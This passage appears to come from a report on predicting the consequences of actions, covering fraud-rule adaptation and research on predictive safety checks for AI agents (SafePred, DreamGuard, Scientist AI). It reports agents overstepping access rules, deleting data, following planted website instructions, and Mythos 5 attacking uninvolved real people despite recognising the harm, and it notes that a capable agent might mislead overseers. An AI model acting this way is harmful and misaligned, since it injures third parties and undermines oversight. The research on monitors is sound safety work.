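European payments are an example of fraud changing after a new control. Since 2020, EU rules have required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which usually means payers must prove who they are in two different ways. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), finds that the rate of card fraud was about 17 times higher for payments with a party outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not require these checks, than for domestic payments. Some of that gap may have other causes. Total fraud still rose by 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion, though it stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The EBA (2025) adds that newer frauds often target payments exempt from the checks, or trick customers into approving the payment themselves.

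Such a shift can also change who pays. More than half of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 involved manipulation of the payer, and customers bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers, compared with 38% on cards. If a stricter card rule led fraudsters to trick the bank's customers into making transfers, the bank's losses might fall while its customers' losses rose, and the rule would look successful in a consequence model that counted only the bank's money.

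Suppose fraudsters adapt to the bank's new rule so that its savings halve every 30 days. The rule still blocks 2,000 legitimate payments a day, because honest customers have no reason to change how they pay, so the $9,100 daily cost persists. After t days, the daily net gain in dollars is

30,000 × 2^(−t/30) − 9,100

This reaches zero when t = 30 × log₂(30,000 / 9,100), which is about 52 days. (The halving time is invented, like the other figures.)

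| Days since adoption | Savings per day | Net gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30,000 | +$20,900 |
| 30 | $15,000 | +$5,900 |
| 60 | $7,500 | −$1,600 |
| 90 | $3,750 | −$5,350 |

A one-month trial would look like a success, because the rule gains money every day that month. By day 52, it has gained roughly $440,000. If the bank then leaves it running, losses cancel that gain by about four and a half months after adoption. Over the first 90 days, a forecast that ignored adaptation would predict a gain of $1.88 million, while the actual gain would be a little over $300,000.

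The bank could respond by updating the rule. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a system, in use at an online retailer, that gives evidence exponentially less weight as it ages to keep up with new tactics. The paper shows lower losses after the system went live, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The choice of rule may also matter. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) simulates an opponent who adapts. In that simulation, a policy of freezing accounts above a fixed risk score lost much more of its accuracy than a policy that rewarded early detection.

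Before withdrawing the rule, the bank would need to know why the rule was stopping fewer frauds. The calculation assumes that fraudsters have found another way to take money from the same bank. If they have instead given up or moved to another bank, the rule is still saving money, because they might return once it is gone. Letting through a random 1% of the payments it would block cannot distinguish these cases, since fraudsters who have stopped trying won't appear in the sample. The bank might have to switch the rule off for long enough that fraudsters notice, and accept the losses if they come back.

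## Trained models as predictors, and whether agents use what they predict

Sandboxes and digital twins are little help with a system that the company can't copy, such as a government filing portal. For such systems, some developers use a world model, a trained model that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. It learns from examples what usually follows an action, so it can make predictions about a system that nobody has mapped or copied. An ordinary language model can serve as a world model without further training, because the text it learned from includes many descriptions of what happens when somebody submits a form or deletes a folder.

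A world model used as a safety check takes as input the current state, the proposed action and a list of rules. It usually outputs a judgement of whether the action is risky, the rules the action would break, and a written explanation. The agent may then revise the action, or a separate program may block it and request another.

This output is narrower than the record of effects that a consequence model should produce. The bank's stricter fraud rule might break no written rules. The check would then pass it without estimating the 2,000 legitimate payments it blocks each day.

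A world model can also predict well but leave out information that matters for safety. In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues explain that a model trained to help an agent reach a goal may keep only the information that affects the goal. For example, a model trained on freeing up storage might represent two volumes of the same size identically, even if only one holds production data.

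### SafePred

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. The check is meant to catch actions that look harmless at first but cause trouble later, such as cleaning up log files that auditors will need. In another example, an agent gets a project to run by changing the system-wide version of Python. Other software relies on the old version, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the system.

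Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent proposes deleting a server's logs. SafePred would work like this:

1. Before the task starts, a language model turns the company's safety documents into a list of rules, merges duplicates, and adds a general rule that every action should serve the user's task. One of the company's own rules might be to keep audit records for a year.
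2. The world model, which is also a language model, receives a text description of the screen, the proposed deletion, the user's request, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
3. It writes a short-term prediction (the files disappear and the disk has more space) and a long-term one (auditors can no longer trace who used the server). The long-term prediction skips the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step simulation unreliable when screens change unexpectedly.
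4. It lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break and explains why. A fixed formula converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the agent can go ahead. Otherwise the agent receives the explanation and a suggested alternative, such as moving the logs to an archive. It rewrites its plan and proposes another action, which SafePred checks in the same way, up to a maximum number of attempts.

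The first step matters because without a rule that mentions audit records, the world model could correctly predict their loss and still find no violation, since deleting the logs does serve the user's task. Chen and colleagues likewise found that vague rules limit how well SafePred works.

SafePred was tested on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP, with an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The OS-Harm tests used two groups of office and programming tasks, 100 in all, in which the agent may misbehave or encounter hostile instructions. In WASP, attackers have planted instructions on websites. HarmonyGuard, an earlier check, judges each action only by the present state and also gives the agent feedback.

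| | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but better prediction may not be the main reason. When Chen and colleagues had the two checks label individual steps from WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. That 1.1-point difference can hardly explain the 21-point difference in completed tasks. The advice and replanning that follow a block probably account for more of it.

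The evidence that SafePred foresees delayed harm is much weaker than it looks in the table. Only 44 of the 100 tasks from OS-Harm involve long-term risks, and the agent followed the rules in 41 of those with no check and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper gives a completion rate of 35% for these 44 tasks, but that is the rate for all 100, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 comes to 35%. The paper's other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without it. None of the tasks appears to be the deleted-logs example. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations.

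### DreamGuard

SafePred nearly tripled the average time per task, because a language model has to write out each prediction. It also raised the average number of tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) from about 133,000 to 248,000 per task. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written prediction with a compact risk state, a fixed-size set of numbers that summarizes everything the agent has done so far.

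Each time the agent acts, a small neural network updates this state using the action and its result. When the agent proposes its next action, the network predicts the state that would follow and calculates two scores from it. One estimates whether the action itself is hazardous, and the other whether the steps so far are leading towards a hazard. In Lin and colleagues' example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Each step could be routine, but together they leak the file.

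To teach the network to recognize such a sequence, the researchers gave the steps before a hazard a target score that decreases with distance. For a step that comes k steps before the first hazardous one, the target is

exp(−(k − 1) / ρ)

where ρ controls how quickly the warning fades. If ρ were 2, the step just before the public link would have a target of 1, and a step three before it would have a target of 0.37. Steps too far from the hazard get a target of zero.

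In use, DreamGuard averages the second score over time in two ways, so that a single odd step has less influence, and combines both averages with the first score. Leaving out the weights, the formula is

S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 would give a combined risk of 0.66, so several low scores can produce a high combined risk. DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate hazard score is high, holds it if only the combined risk is high, and otherwise allows it.

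Lin and colleagues compared DreamGuard with SafePred and several other checks on four benchmarks. They had trained DreamGuard on separate cases from one of the benchmarks, SafetyDrift, in which risk builds up over many steps.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
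| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds. On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. This is promising, but the percentages suggest that the test had only a few dozen cases, and DreamGuard performed clearly worse on the benchmarks it had not trained on. Predicting the next state seems to help. Without it, false alarms on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, and DreamGuard caught slightly fewer unsafe runs.

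SafePred's figures here look much worse than those Chen and colleagues reported, but the two tests measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured how an agent behaved after receiving SafePred's advice. Lin and colleagues measured whether SafePred flagged unsafe runs, in tasks that mostly involve calling tools. They were also testing a competitor to their own system. Even so, a company should not expect 97% or 99% from SafePred on tasks unlike those in its original tests.

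DreamGuard doesn't suggest a safer action. If it holds a file transfer, for example, an engineer sees that the score was high but gets no written prediction to check against the facts.

### Advice compared with blocking

Most evaluations of these checks measure only how safe the agent was at the end. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, also examined whether the predictions were right and whether the agents used them. They compared three arrangements:

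- No prediction: the agent relies on its own reasoning.
- Advice: the agent may consult a predictor and may ignore what it predicts.
- Blocking: the predictor checks each eligible action, and a program returns risky ones to the agent for revision and another check.

The predictor followed SafePred's design. The researchers tested four agents, and in the main comparison the same model served as both agent and predictor. One environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital tasks such as publishing reports and filing forms, with limits on which tools and data the agent may use. These are the results on a scale from 0 to 100, where the safety score falls as the agent oversteps more of those limits:

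| Agent | Safety: none / advice / blocking | Completion: none / advice / blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

Blocking raised the safety score of all four agents, but it cut GLM's completion score by more than eight points and used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction. Advice raised the safety score of two agents and lowered it for the other two. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since Qwen's safety score without prediction was 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of results.

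The other environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks. Blocking used about 3.2 times as many tokens there, and its effect on safety was mixed. The share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM and slightly for the other two models. These figures are also noisy. GPT-5.6-Terra's share fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when it could ask for advice, although it never asked, so either the fall was chance or mentioning the tool changed the agent's behaviour.

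A correct prediction can fail to prevent harm, as one household run shows. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The predictor flagged the danger, and the program blocked the action and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so the agent again proposed pouring. The predictor then gave a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, even though the strip was still live. The agent poured, and the run failed its safety check.

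Any system that lets an agent keep proposing actions gives harmful ones more chances to get through. Suppose, for illustration, that a predictor wrongly passes 5% of harmful actions and an agent proposes ten harmful versions of the same step. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Limiting attempts reduces this risk but also gives the agent fewer chances to find a safe alternative.

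### How many risks the predictors missed

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs for which they already knew which actions had broken a rule. They asked each model about the proposed action and later ones, up to the sixth action in digital tasks and the third in household tasks.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how useful a predictor was. Several of the models had fairly high accuracy but low risk recall, which is the share of risky actions that a predictor catches. Suppose that 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a predictor flags two of those and nothing else. It is right about 92 actions, so its accuracy is 92%, but its risk recall is only 20%.

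Recall often fell after the first action, sometimes sharply, while accuracy stayed about the same. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, had fairly stable recall when asked directly about a later action, and some other models' recall recovered at later steps.

The test may exaggerate how badly these predictors would do as safety checks. To judge the fourth action, a model first had to predict what the agent would do before it, so some errors were about the agent's choices rather than their effects. The scoring also required the model to match each outcome to the right step. A model that predicted a data leak at the third action, when it happened at the fourth, was marked wrong on both, though its warning would have been useful to anyone deciding whether to let the agent continue.

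### Why wrong predictions can still make agents look safe

If an agent becomes safer because it understands a prediction, spoiling the prediction should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tried this by altering the predictor's output before it reached the agent or the blocking program. These are some of the results for Qwen on the digital tasks:

| What the check used | Safety | Completion |
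|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions, with blocking | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced by irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction fully inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Full inversion reversed the predictor's judgement, so the program blocked actions the predictor rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. This gave the highest safety score in the table, most likely because the predictor rated most actions safe, so inversion blocked most of the agent's work and left it few chances to overstep a limit. The effect was even more extreme with Gemini, which had a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

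A high safety score is therefore evidence of foresight only if completion also stays high. By that standard, Qwen's normal predictions contained useful information, because they raised safety by 8.3 points and lowered completion by only 1.2. Comparing the predictor with random blocking at the same rate would have shown how much of the 8.3-point gain came from blocking the right actions rather than from blocking actions at all.

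Four of the five alterations, including the irrelevant text, kept the predictor's judgement of whether the action was risky and damaged only the material around it. Qwen's high safety score with irrelevant text therefore shows only that the program could still block risky actions without a good explanation. The explanation seems to have helped Qwen find an acceptable way to finish its task, since completion fell by more than ten points without it. GLM showed the same pattern. Gemini became less safe and completed fewer tasks when its explanations were empty, irrelevant or damaged, so at least one agent apparently used their content to behave more safely.

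Replacing predictions with the observed result of a sandbox run raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 but made Qwen and GLM no safer. An accurate result for one action doesn't stop the agent from making a bad choice two actions later, and a sandbox reveals only the violations its checks cover.

### Agents that foresee harm and act anyway

Blocking an action doesn't require the agent to understand the prediction, but advice only helps if the agent understands it, and agents often use advice badly. In Zhao and colleagues' digital tasks, agents that could consult a predictor did so in 25% to 47% of runs. After consulting it, they changed their next action about 90% of the time, but only 0% to 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. In one run, an agent consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report because it recognized that filing was irreversible.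 The predictor estimated the risk at zero, the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

Agents can leave a simulator unused even when its predictions are correct. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an optional simulator for tasks such as crossing a frozen lake, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes around a grid. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. GPT-5 used it in 21% of runs and the smallest Qwen model in 7%.

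Using the simulator more often didn't reliably help. Llama-4-Maverick called it in nearly every run, and its average success rate fell from 35% to 27%. The largest average improvement for any model was two percentage points. When Qian and colleagues instructed the models to simulate every action before taking it, average success fell on every task. Some agents kept replanning without making progress, and some misread the results. Runs with more simulator calls also tended to fail more often, though this may be partly because agents call the simulator when a task is already going badly.

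These models are from 2025 or earlier, but GPT-5.6-Terra, a much newer model, also consulted the predictor infrequently, in only a quarter of Zhao and colleagues' digital tasks and none of their household tasks.

Qian and colleagues also gave the models an optional video generator that could simulate scenes for questions about images. Seven of the nine models used it for fewer than 10% of the questions, and GPT-5 never used it. When it helped, it was mostly by confirming an answer the model already had. But if that answer was wrong, a plausible video of it could reinforce the mistake. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them. For the agent that found a mismatched credential at PocketOS, this would have meant predicting the results of three actions: deleting the volume, asking for a new credential, and stopping, instead of considering only whether the deletion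 looked safe.

An agent may also not act on what it knows. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. They recreated the situation in simulation. According to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express, they gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether attacking would be harmful. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results.

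The model could evidently make the prediction but did not act on it. A program that prompted the model with the same question before each action, and blocked the action whenever the answer was "harmful", might have stopped many of these attacks. Someone other than the agent would have to decide when to ask, and the agent must not be able to overrule the answer.

### A predictor that does not act

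*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating prediction from action completely. It describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be to check an agent's actions before they are carried out. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an action causes harm, and a program would block the action if the probability was too high. Yoshua Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

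The argument for using a separate system to predict consequences is that an agent is a poor judge of its own actions. Training rewards the agent for completing tasks, which may bias it towards predicting that its preferred action is safe. A very capable agent might even mislead people to get an action approved. A system with no stake in the outcome would be less prone to either problem.

The proposal also deals with overconfidence. A Scientist AI would have one part that generates theories to explain what it has observed, and another that answers questions by weighing those theories according to how probable they are. Suppose that, before the PocketOS deletion, the evidence had supported two theories. One, with a probability of 90%, was that only the test environment used the volume. The other, with a probability of 10%, was that the volume also held production data. (These numbers are invented.)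 A predictor that relied on the likelier theory would have expected no harm. Weighing both gives

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 10%

which is a good reason to find out what is on the volume before deleting it.

The 2025 paper is a research plan, and the checks described above test only parts of the idea. DreamGuard's network cannot take actions, yet it raised false alarms in up to 29.4% of safe runs. Zhao and colleagues gave the Qwen agent a separate predictor, first Gemini and then DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Blocking raised the agent's safety score by 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.7 with DeepSeek, compared with 8.3 when Qwen checked itself. This result suggests that using a different model isn't enough, but it is weak evidence against separation, because these predictors were all ordinary language models and none weighed competing theories as Bengio proposes.

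Wang and colleagues point out that a predictor's assessment counts as evidence only if the predictor is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates and its simulations cover the conditions in which that system will operate. An agent and a predictor trained on much the same text may have the same gaps in knowledge. For example, neither may have learned that a particular hosting company keeps backups on the same volume as the data.

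Weighing theories is also hard in practice because the number of possible explanations for what an agent observes is enormous. A Scientist AI would have to approximate the calculation, and nobody has shown that an approximation would stay reliable for actions unlike those in its training data. Reliability is especially hard to test when harms are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 approved actions cause harm, a developer would need to observe about 30,000 approved actions with no harm. Even then, the result would apply only to similar actions in similar conditions.

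## Why later effects are harder to predict than immediate ones

A dry run can list the records that a command would delete, but a bank has no such way to list the customers who will leave over the next six months. This is partly because people are harder to model than databases, but even within a single system, predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. For example, the language models that Zhao and colleagues tested as predictors often missed more risks after an agent's first action. A prediction's horizon is how many steps or how much time ahead it reaches, and several problems get worse as the horizon grows.

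### Errors compound

Many predictors forecast one step and then use that forecast as the starting point for the next. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten steps right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls this the textbook picture and finds that real results can be better or worse.

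One reason is that some systems enlarge an early error while others shrink it. Suppose each forecast adds a new error of up to ε, and the system multiplies any existing error by L at every step. After H steps, the error is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε × (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an approximate version of this formula. If L is 1.2, errors of one unit per step can add up to 26 units after ten steps. If L is 0.8, the total never exceeds 5 units, however long the forecast.

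Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, measured the decline in a simulated company. Predictors received the company's history and its next actions, and forecast its cash, subscribers, business accounts and unresolved problems. These are the scores, where 100 is best:

| Predictor | One step ahead | Ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that nothing changes | 90.1 | 59.2 |
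| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 69.5 |
| The researchers' own model | 93.8 | 81.7 |

GPT-5.2's forecasts clearly got worse the more steps ahead it predicted. But its lead over a baseline that assumes nothing changes grew from 2.6 to 10.3 points, so its high score at one step is mostly due to how little changes in one step.

The researchers also added a false statement that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week. A predictor that used each forecast to make the next scored 8 to 14 points lower at every horizon. Their own model, which writes out all the changes in one pass, scored only 1.7 points lower on average. Extra training explains part of this difference, since an earlier version of the one-pass model scored 5.4 points lower.

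The best method can depend on how far ahead one is predicting. In text adventure games, a step-by-step predictor forecast the player's score better than a one-pass model one step ahead, with an error of 0.2 points compared with 1.3. Twenty steps ahead, the one-pass model was better, with an error of 2.2 points compared with 4.7.

A predictor can also score well even if its forecasts depend little on the action. Wang and colleagues continued the same company history in three ways, including aggressive growth and cost cutting. Only their own model's forecasts reliably matched the actions it was given. A model that just extends recent trends could be fairly accurate and still be useless for comparing an action with the baseline.

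Forecast errors do more harm when an agent uses the forecasts to choose between actions, because it tends to pick an action whose forecast is too optimistic, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world-model safety. Suppose ten versions of a fraud rule are equally good, and the forecasts of their monthly gains have random errors with a standard deviation of $50,000. The version with the best forecast will, on average, look about $77,000 better than it is. Longer forecasts have larger errors, so this bias also grows with the horizon.

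Comparing forecasts with observations along the way helps, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no known remedy eliminates the problem. For an irreversible action such as a deletion, the first observation comes too late to change the outcome.

### Possible paths multiply

If a bank blocks a customer's payment, the customer might try again, use another card, phone the bank or give up. If there are four possibilities at every step, there are 16 paths after two steps and 256 after four. If all 256 are equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.4%, so an analyst who ignored every path with a probability below 1% would ignore all of them.

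A simulation can draw paths at random instead of listing them all, and the accuracy of the average depends on how many it draws, not on how many exist. Rare disasters remain a problem, because 1,000 draws will miss an outcome with a 1 in 10,000 chance about 90% of the time.

Effects can spread along many paths in software too. *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025) cites systems with between 4,000 and 300,000 interacting services. Limiting how far effects are traced, as GuardedAct does at three hops, keeps the calculation manageable but misses any harm that spreads further.

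### Links are missing from the map

If a dependency graph contains a random 95% of the real links, it has a 95% chance of showing an effect one link away, but only a 77% chance of showing a complete chain of five links.

The gaps in real dependency maps follow patterns. Some mapping tools rely on tracing code inside each service, so they miss old or third-party software that lacks it. *Key Considerations for Auto-Scaling* (2025) found that graphs built by watching traffic between services can also be incomplete or misleading. Other links matter only when something has already gone wrong. For example, GitHub stores its own source code on github.com, so its engineers would need a working GitHub to deploy a repair to GitHub if the company didn't keep a separate copy of the code.

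Ingram and Birarda, in *You’ve Got (Too Much) Mail*, describe an outage at the messaging company Discord on 25 March 2026 that involved a less obvious link. It began with a routine change, in which engineers moved the service that manages users' sessions to fewer, larger servers:

1. The change shut down half of that service's servers in one zone before they had handed over their work. This ended 17% of all sessions, and the users' devices reconnected at once.
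2. The reconnections caused the voice service to open a flood of connections to Discord's more than 25,000 media servers.
3. All the new connections had to pass through processes that handle one message at a time, and a queue built up.
4. The voice servers' regular reports that they were still working had to pass through the same queue. When the reports stopped arriving, the system treated most of those servers as gone and sent their work to the few that remained, which then failed too.

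For more than three hours, users were mostly unable to start or join calls, although the wave of reconnections had passed within about 20 minutes. A dependency graph might have shown that voice calls rely on sessions, but it would not have shown that connections and status reports shared a queue inside a software library. The engineers discovered this only during the outage.

A small trial might have missed it as well, because the queue was harmless at normal loads. In Discord's later tests, a backlog of about 100,000 messages made each connection take roughly a millisecond longer to start. With a backlog of a million messages and 100 new requests a second, the process could never catch up.

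### People respond

Fraudsters adapt to a new rule, the bank adjusts the rule, and the fraudsters adapt again. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* describes a condition under which this cycle settles down: people must react mildly enough to each change that the next adjustment is smaller than the last.

For example, the bank might lower its rule's payment threshold by $100. If each later adjustment is half as large as the one before, the changes are $100, $50, $25 and so on, and the threshold settles $200 below where it started. If each adjustment has to be 20% larger than the last, the changes are $100, $120, $144 and so on, and the threshold never settles. The first adjustment is the same in both cases, so the bank couldn't tell which sequence to expect by measuring its immediate effect. Predictions are even harder when many firms react to one another.

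Users' responses can also change over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It describes an experiment in which Facebook turned off several quality filters, including its clickbait filter, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

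The experts consider such reversals rare. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data. The size of an effect is less stable. A notification badge at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but only 2.5% later. At Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of a change in advertising could more than double between two months and one year.

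This is fairly good evidence that short tests usually show the right direction of an effect. However, Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that companies usually stop a test early if its effect is very large, so the longest tests are not a typical sample. Two months is also short for the bank, whose annoyed customers may take six months to leave.

### Outcomes arrive late

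Forecasters improve by comparing predictions with results, but a bank may not know for weeks or months whether a payment was fraudulent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the blind period and simulates waits of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 payments. Automatic monitoring always detected changes in what the incoming payments looked like. It missed changes in which payments were fraudulent when the payments still looked the same, and fraudsters try to make their payments look ordinary.

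Suppose that complete fraud figures take 60 days to arrive and that the fraud rule's savings halve every 30 days, as in the earlier calculation. On day 60, the bank has complete figures only up to day 0, when it adopted the rule and the net gain was $20,900 a day. By day 60, the rule is losing $1,600 a day. The bank doesn't receive the complete figures for day 52, when the rule broke even, until day 112, and it loses about $250,000 between those two days.

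Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that, without a further assumption, the bank could not use its old results to prove that the rule is still safe. Two worlds could have identical records up to today, with all of today's automatic decisions correct in one and wrong in the other. No calculation on the records can distinguish the two worlds.

Deng's method assumes a limit on how fast the error rate can change. It starts with a random sample of past decisions whose outcomes are now known, calculates a cautious estimate of the error rate, and adds an allowance for the age of the sample. Suppose a bank tolerates fraud in 1% of the payments it approves automatically. If the cautious estimate is 0.4% and the rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points a day, the bank can rely on the sample for 60 days. Someone at the bank has to choose the 0.01 figure, and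 the guarantee may not hold if the error rate rises faster than that.

According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), late results make a measurement out of date but do not bias it, provided that neither the decision nor the outcome affects which results arrive. Fraud records rarely meet this condition, because a bank that blocks a payment often never learns whether the payment was genuine.

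### Records show only what followed the action taken

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* contains an extreme example of the selective labels problem described in earlier sections, which can be illustrated with lending. A lender has two types of applicant, A and B. Type A makes up 90% of applicants, and everyone of both types would repay. The lender's model can rate the types equally or rate B higher, up to some maximum. With complete information, rating them equally would be best.

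A lender that starts with a slight preference for B lends only to B. All of its loans do well, so retraining pushes the preference to its maximum, even though nobody changes their behavior in response to the model. Because the lender never lends to A, it never learns that A would have repaid, and more records from the same policy would not show this.

Replaying past payments has a related weakness. In the *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests, a payment that the system would have blocked still appears in the history it uses for later decisions. The bank's forecast of 2,000 blocked payments a day could be wrong for a similar reason. If the new rule blocked a traveller's first payment abroad, the traveller might phone the bank, which would then allow the rest. A simple replay might count ten blocked payments for that trip, when only one would have failed.

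### When past records are enough

Under certain conditions, ordinary records do give the right answer. If they contain everything relevant about the state of the system, and nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome, then

P(outcome | state, do(action)) = P(outcome | state, action)

What followed a change in similar past cases shows what the same change would cause now. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) explains that a predictor trained on records of such cases can learn the effects of actions without a special method for handling causes. The records must also include enough examples of each action in each kind of situation.

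Organizations seldom meet these conditions because their staff act on information they don't record. For example, a fraud manager might tighten a rule after hearing from another bank that an attack is coming, and the records would show only a strict rule followed by a lot of fraud. Banks also tend to change a rule for everyone at once, which leaves no similar customers under the old rule for comparison.

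Microsoft was able to measure the resulting error when it switched on a new Windows feature for a random group of computers and let other users turn it on themselves. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) tried to recover the result of the random test from the records of users who could choose whether to turn the feature on. They succeeded on one measure of performance after adjusting carefully for differences between the computers. But they estimated a fall of 54% on the measure that the feature was meant to change, when the true fall was 43%.

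An estimate like that would be good enough for deciding whether the feature has any effect, but it could mislead a company weighing the effect against a cost. Estimates from ordinary records can be worse, and in Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment they sometimes had the wrong sign.

AI agents might make the conditions easier to meet. A company can store everything an agent read before it acted, which it can't do with a manager. Agents also choose partly at random, and *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes recording the options an algorithm could have chosen but didn't, and their relative probabilities. Ordinary use then contains many small experiments, but only on options the agent had a real chance of choosing.

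Deliberate experiments are still valuable. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that when users choose which language model to use, a small randomized experiment and a simulator are together enough to compare the models validly. Adding the much larger usage records only makes the comparison more precise.

### A test in which every cause is known

Madapathi tested how much a predictor benefits from learning which variables affect which others. The tests used seven artificial systems in which the true effect of every action was known. Five had 10 variables and two had 20. A planner simulated six possible actions for three steps each. It rejected any action with an unsafe predicted outcome, then chose the best of the rest, or did nothing if none remained. An action's safety depended on a variable downstream of the one it changed.

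The table gives excess safety violations on a scale where a planner with the true model scores 0 and a planner that ignores the effects of its actions scores 1.

| Predictor | 10 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Learns a separate mechanism for each variable | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Best rival, without such a structure | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Learns mechanisms for hidden factors instead | 0.68 | 0.90 |
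| Separate mechanisms, with the true map of causes supplied | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The advantage on small systems could be due to chance, since the structured predictor was safer than the best other predictor in only 8 of 15 paired comparisons. The advantage on large systems comes from only two systems. The evidence is stronger for actions that changed two variables at once, which no predictor had seen in training. For these actions, the scores on small systems were 0.18 and 0.28.

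Learning hidden factors made the planner less safe than any of the alternatives because those factors did not match the variables that the actions changed. For example, the planner treated an action on the third variable as a change to the third hidden factor, which might represent something else. A consequence model for the bank should therefore directly use the quantities that the bank's actions and safety limits refer to, such as blocked payments and waiting times.

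Even with the true dependency graph, the planner was far from perfect. Most of the remaining errors came from learning each mechanism from noisy data and from starting with a slightly wrong estimate of the current state.

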